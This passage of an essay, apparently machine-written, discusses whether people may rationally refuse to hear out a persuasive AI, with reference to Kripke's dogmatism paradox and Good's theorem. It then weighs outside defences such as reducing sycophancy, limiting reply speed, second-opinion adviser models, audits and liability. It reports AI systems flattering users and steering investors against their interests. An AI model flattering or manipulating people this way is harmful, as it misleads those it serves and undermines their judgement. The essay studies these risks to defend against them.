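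Each step looks reasonable, but the same reasoning would let people ignore all evidence against anything they know. Harman replied that new evidence can make people lose knowledge, and most philosophers working on knowledge accepted this. If she hears that the fund has abolished its fee, she may no longer know that it's the worse choice, and then she has no right to assume the news is misleading.

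Kripke saw that a quick-thinking dogmatist can get around this by avoiding the evidence. When the phone rings, the investor still knows that the fund is worse, so she doesn't answer. Her refusal looks just like following a sensible rule against talking to persuasive AI, so that rule needs a better justification than already knowing the answer.

Some philosophers think avoiding evidence is always a mistake. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that gathering evidence gives the best results on average if it takes almost no resources, and Bob Beddor used this result to argue that it's irrational to plan to avoid counterevidence. Veber treats the paradox as a question about how to conduct an inquiry, and recommends "following the argument wherever it leads".

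This is good advice for someone who can tell where an argument leads. But Good's result assumes that getting the evidence takes almost no effort and that the person draws the right conclusions from it. Checking dozens of claims takes time and effort, and the investor may well draw the wrong conclusion from facts that someone else selected. If she expects a conversation to make her beliefs less accurate, she can rationally refuse it.

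An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how someone can ignore evidence without being dogmatic. An auditor who expects to receive a biased list of facts can reasonably ignore it because she has evidence about where the list came from, not because she already knows what the accounts should show. The investor can check whether her own reason for ignoring the AI is also about the source. She is protecting her opinion rather than her judgement if she would gladly listen to the same AI when it praised her favourite fund.

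### Defences outside the person

Refusing to listen works only if people have something better to rely on, such as honest documents or independent experts, and individuals cannot supply these themselves. Defences outside the individual can also protect people who never had training or have forgotten it.

One option is to make the AI less sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help people think a situation through before taking their side.

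Whether companies will keep doing this depends partly on what users want, and the evidence on that conflicts. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that offering people a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic AI didn't reduce their preference for the sycophantic kind. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

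Both findings could be right if people like some flattery but not too much, and ordinary chatbots already supply about that amount. People may also want more flattery when they ask about a quarrel than when they ask about tax. Either way, companies would have little commercial reason to reduce flattery much below its current level.

Limiting how fast an AI replies and how much it writes would address its main advantage over human persuaders. But when Hackenburg and colleagues imposed such limits, the AI was still about as persuasive as coached debaters, and a rough calculation suggests the limits removed only about 30% of its effect. People wouldn't want to wait 90 seconds for every answer about a recipe or a spreadsheet, so the limits would make most sense for AI used for sales or political campaigning.

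A second AI can help too: in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, an outside adviser model cut harmful steering from 65.4% to 30.4%.

Somebody other than the developer has to measure whether any of this is working. *AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security*, a 2026 position paper, calls for researchers to define the kinds of attack on people's thinking, test defences against them, and develop measures of AI's effects on people. Simulated users would let evaluators compare many models cheaply before release, but they can't show what months of use do to a real person. The study of sycophancy and human relationships found effects after three weeks, which a test of single conversations would have missed. A good simulation of how people respond to AI would also help a company make its AI more persuasive.

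Measurements don't change a company's behaviour unless the results have consequences for the company. Regulators could block the release of a model that manipulates people too often. Some experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey wanted independent safety audits before release, and some also wanted developers to be liable for harm. Liability would give a company a reason to look for manipulation that its users can't see, but someone has to prove the harm first. An investor who never discovers that her broker steered her won't sue, so liability would work better if regulators could inspect the broker's instructions and conversations.

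These measures work best on companies that have something to lose. They would do little to stop the fraudster with a downloaded model, and supporters of training are right to worry about him. But he still needs the investor to send him money, and other people can make that harder without finding his AI. If her bank held any large first payment to a new account for a day, she would have that time to reconsider even if she had talked herself out of waiting.
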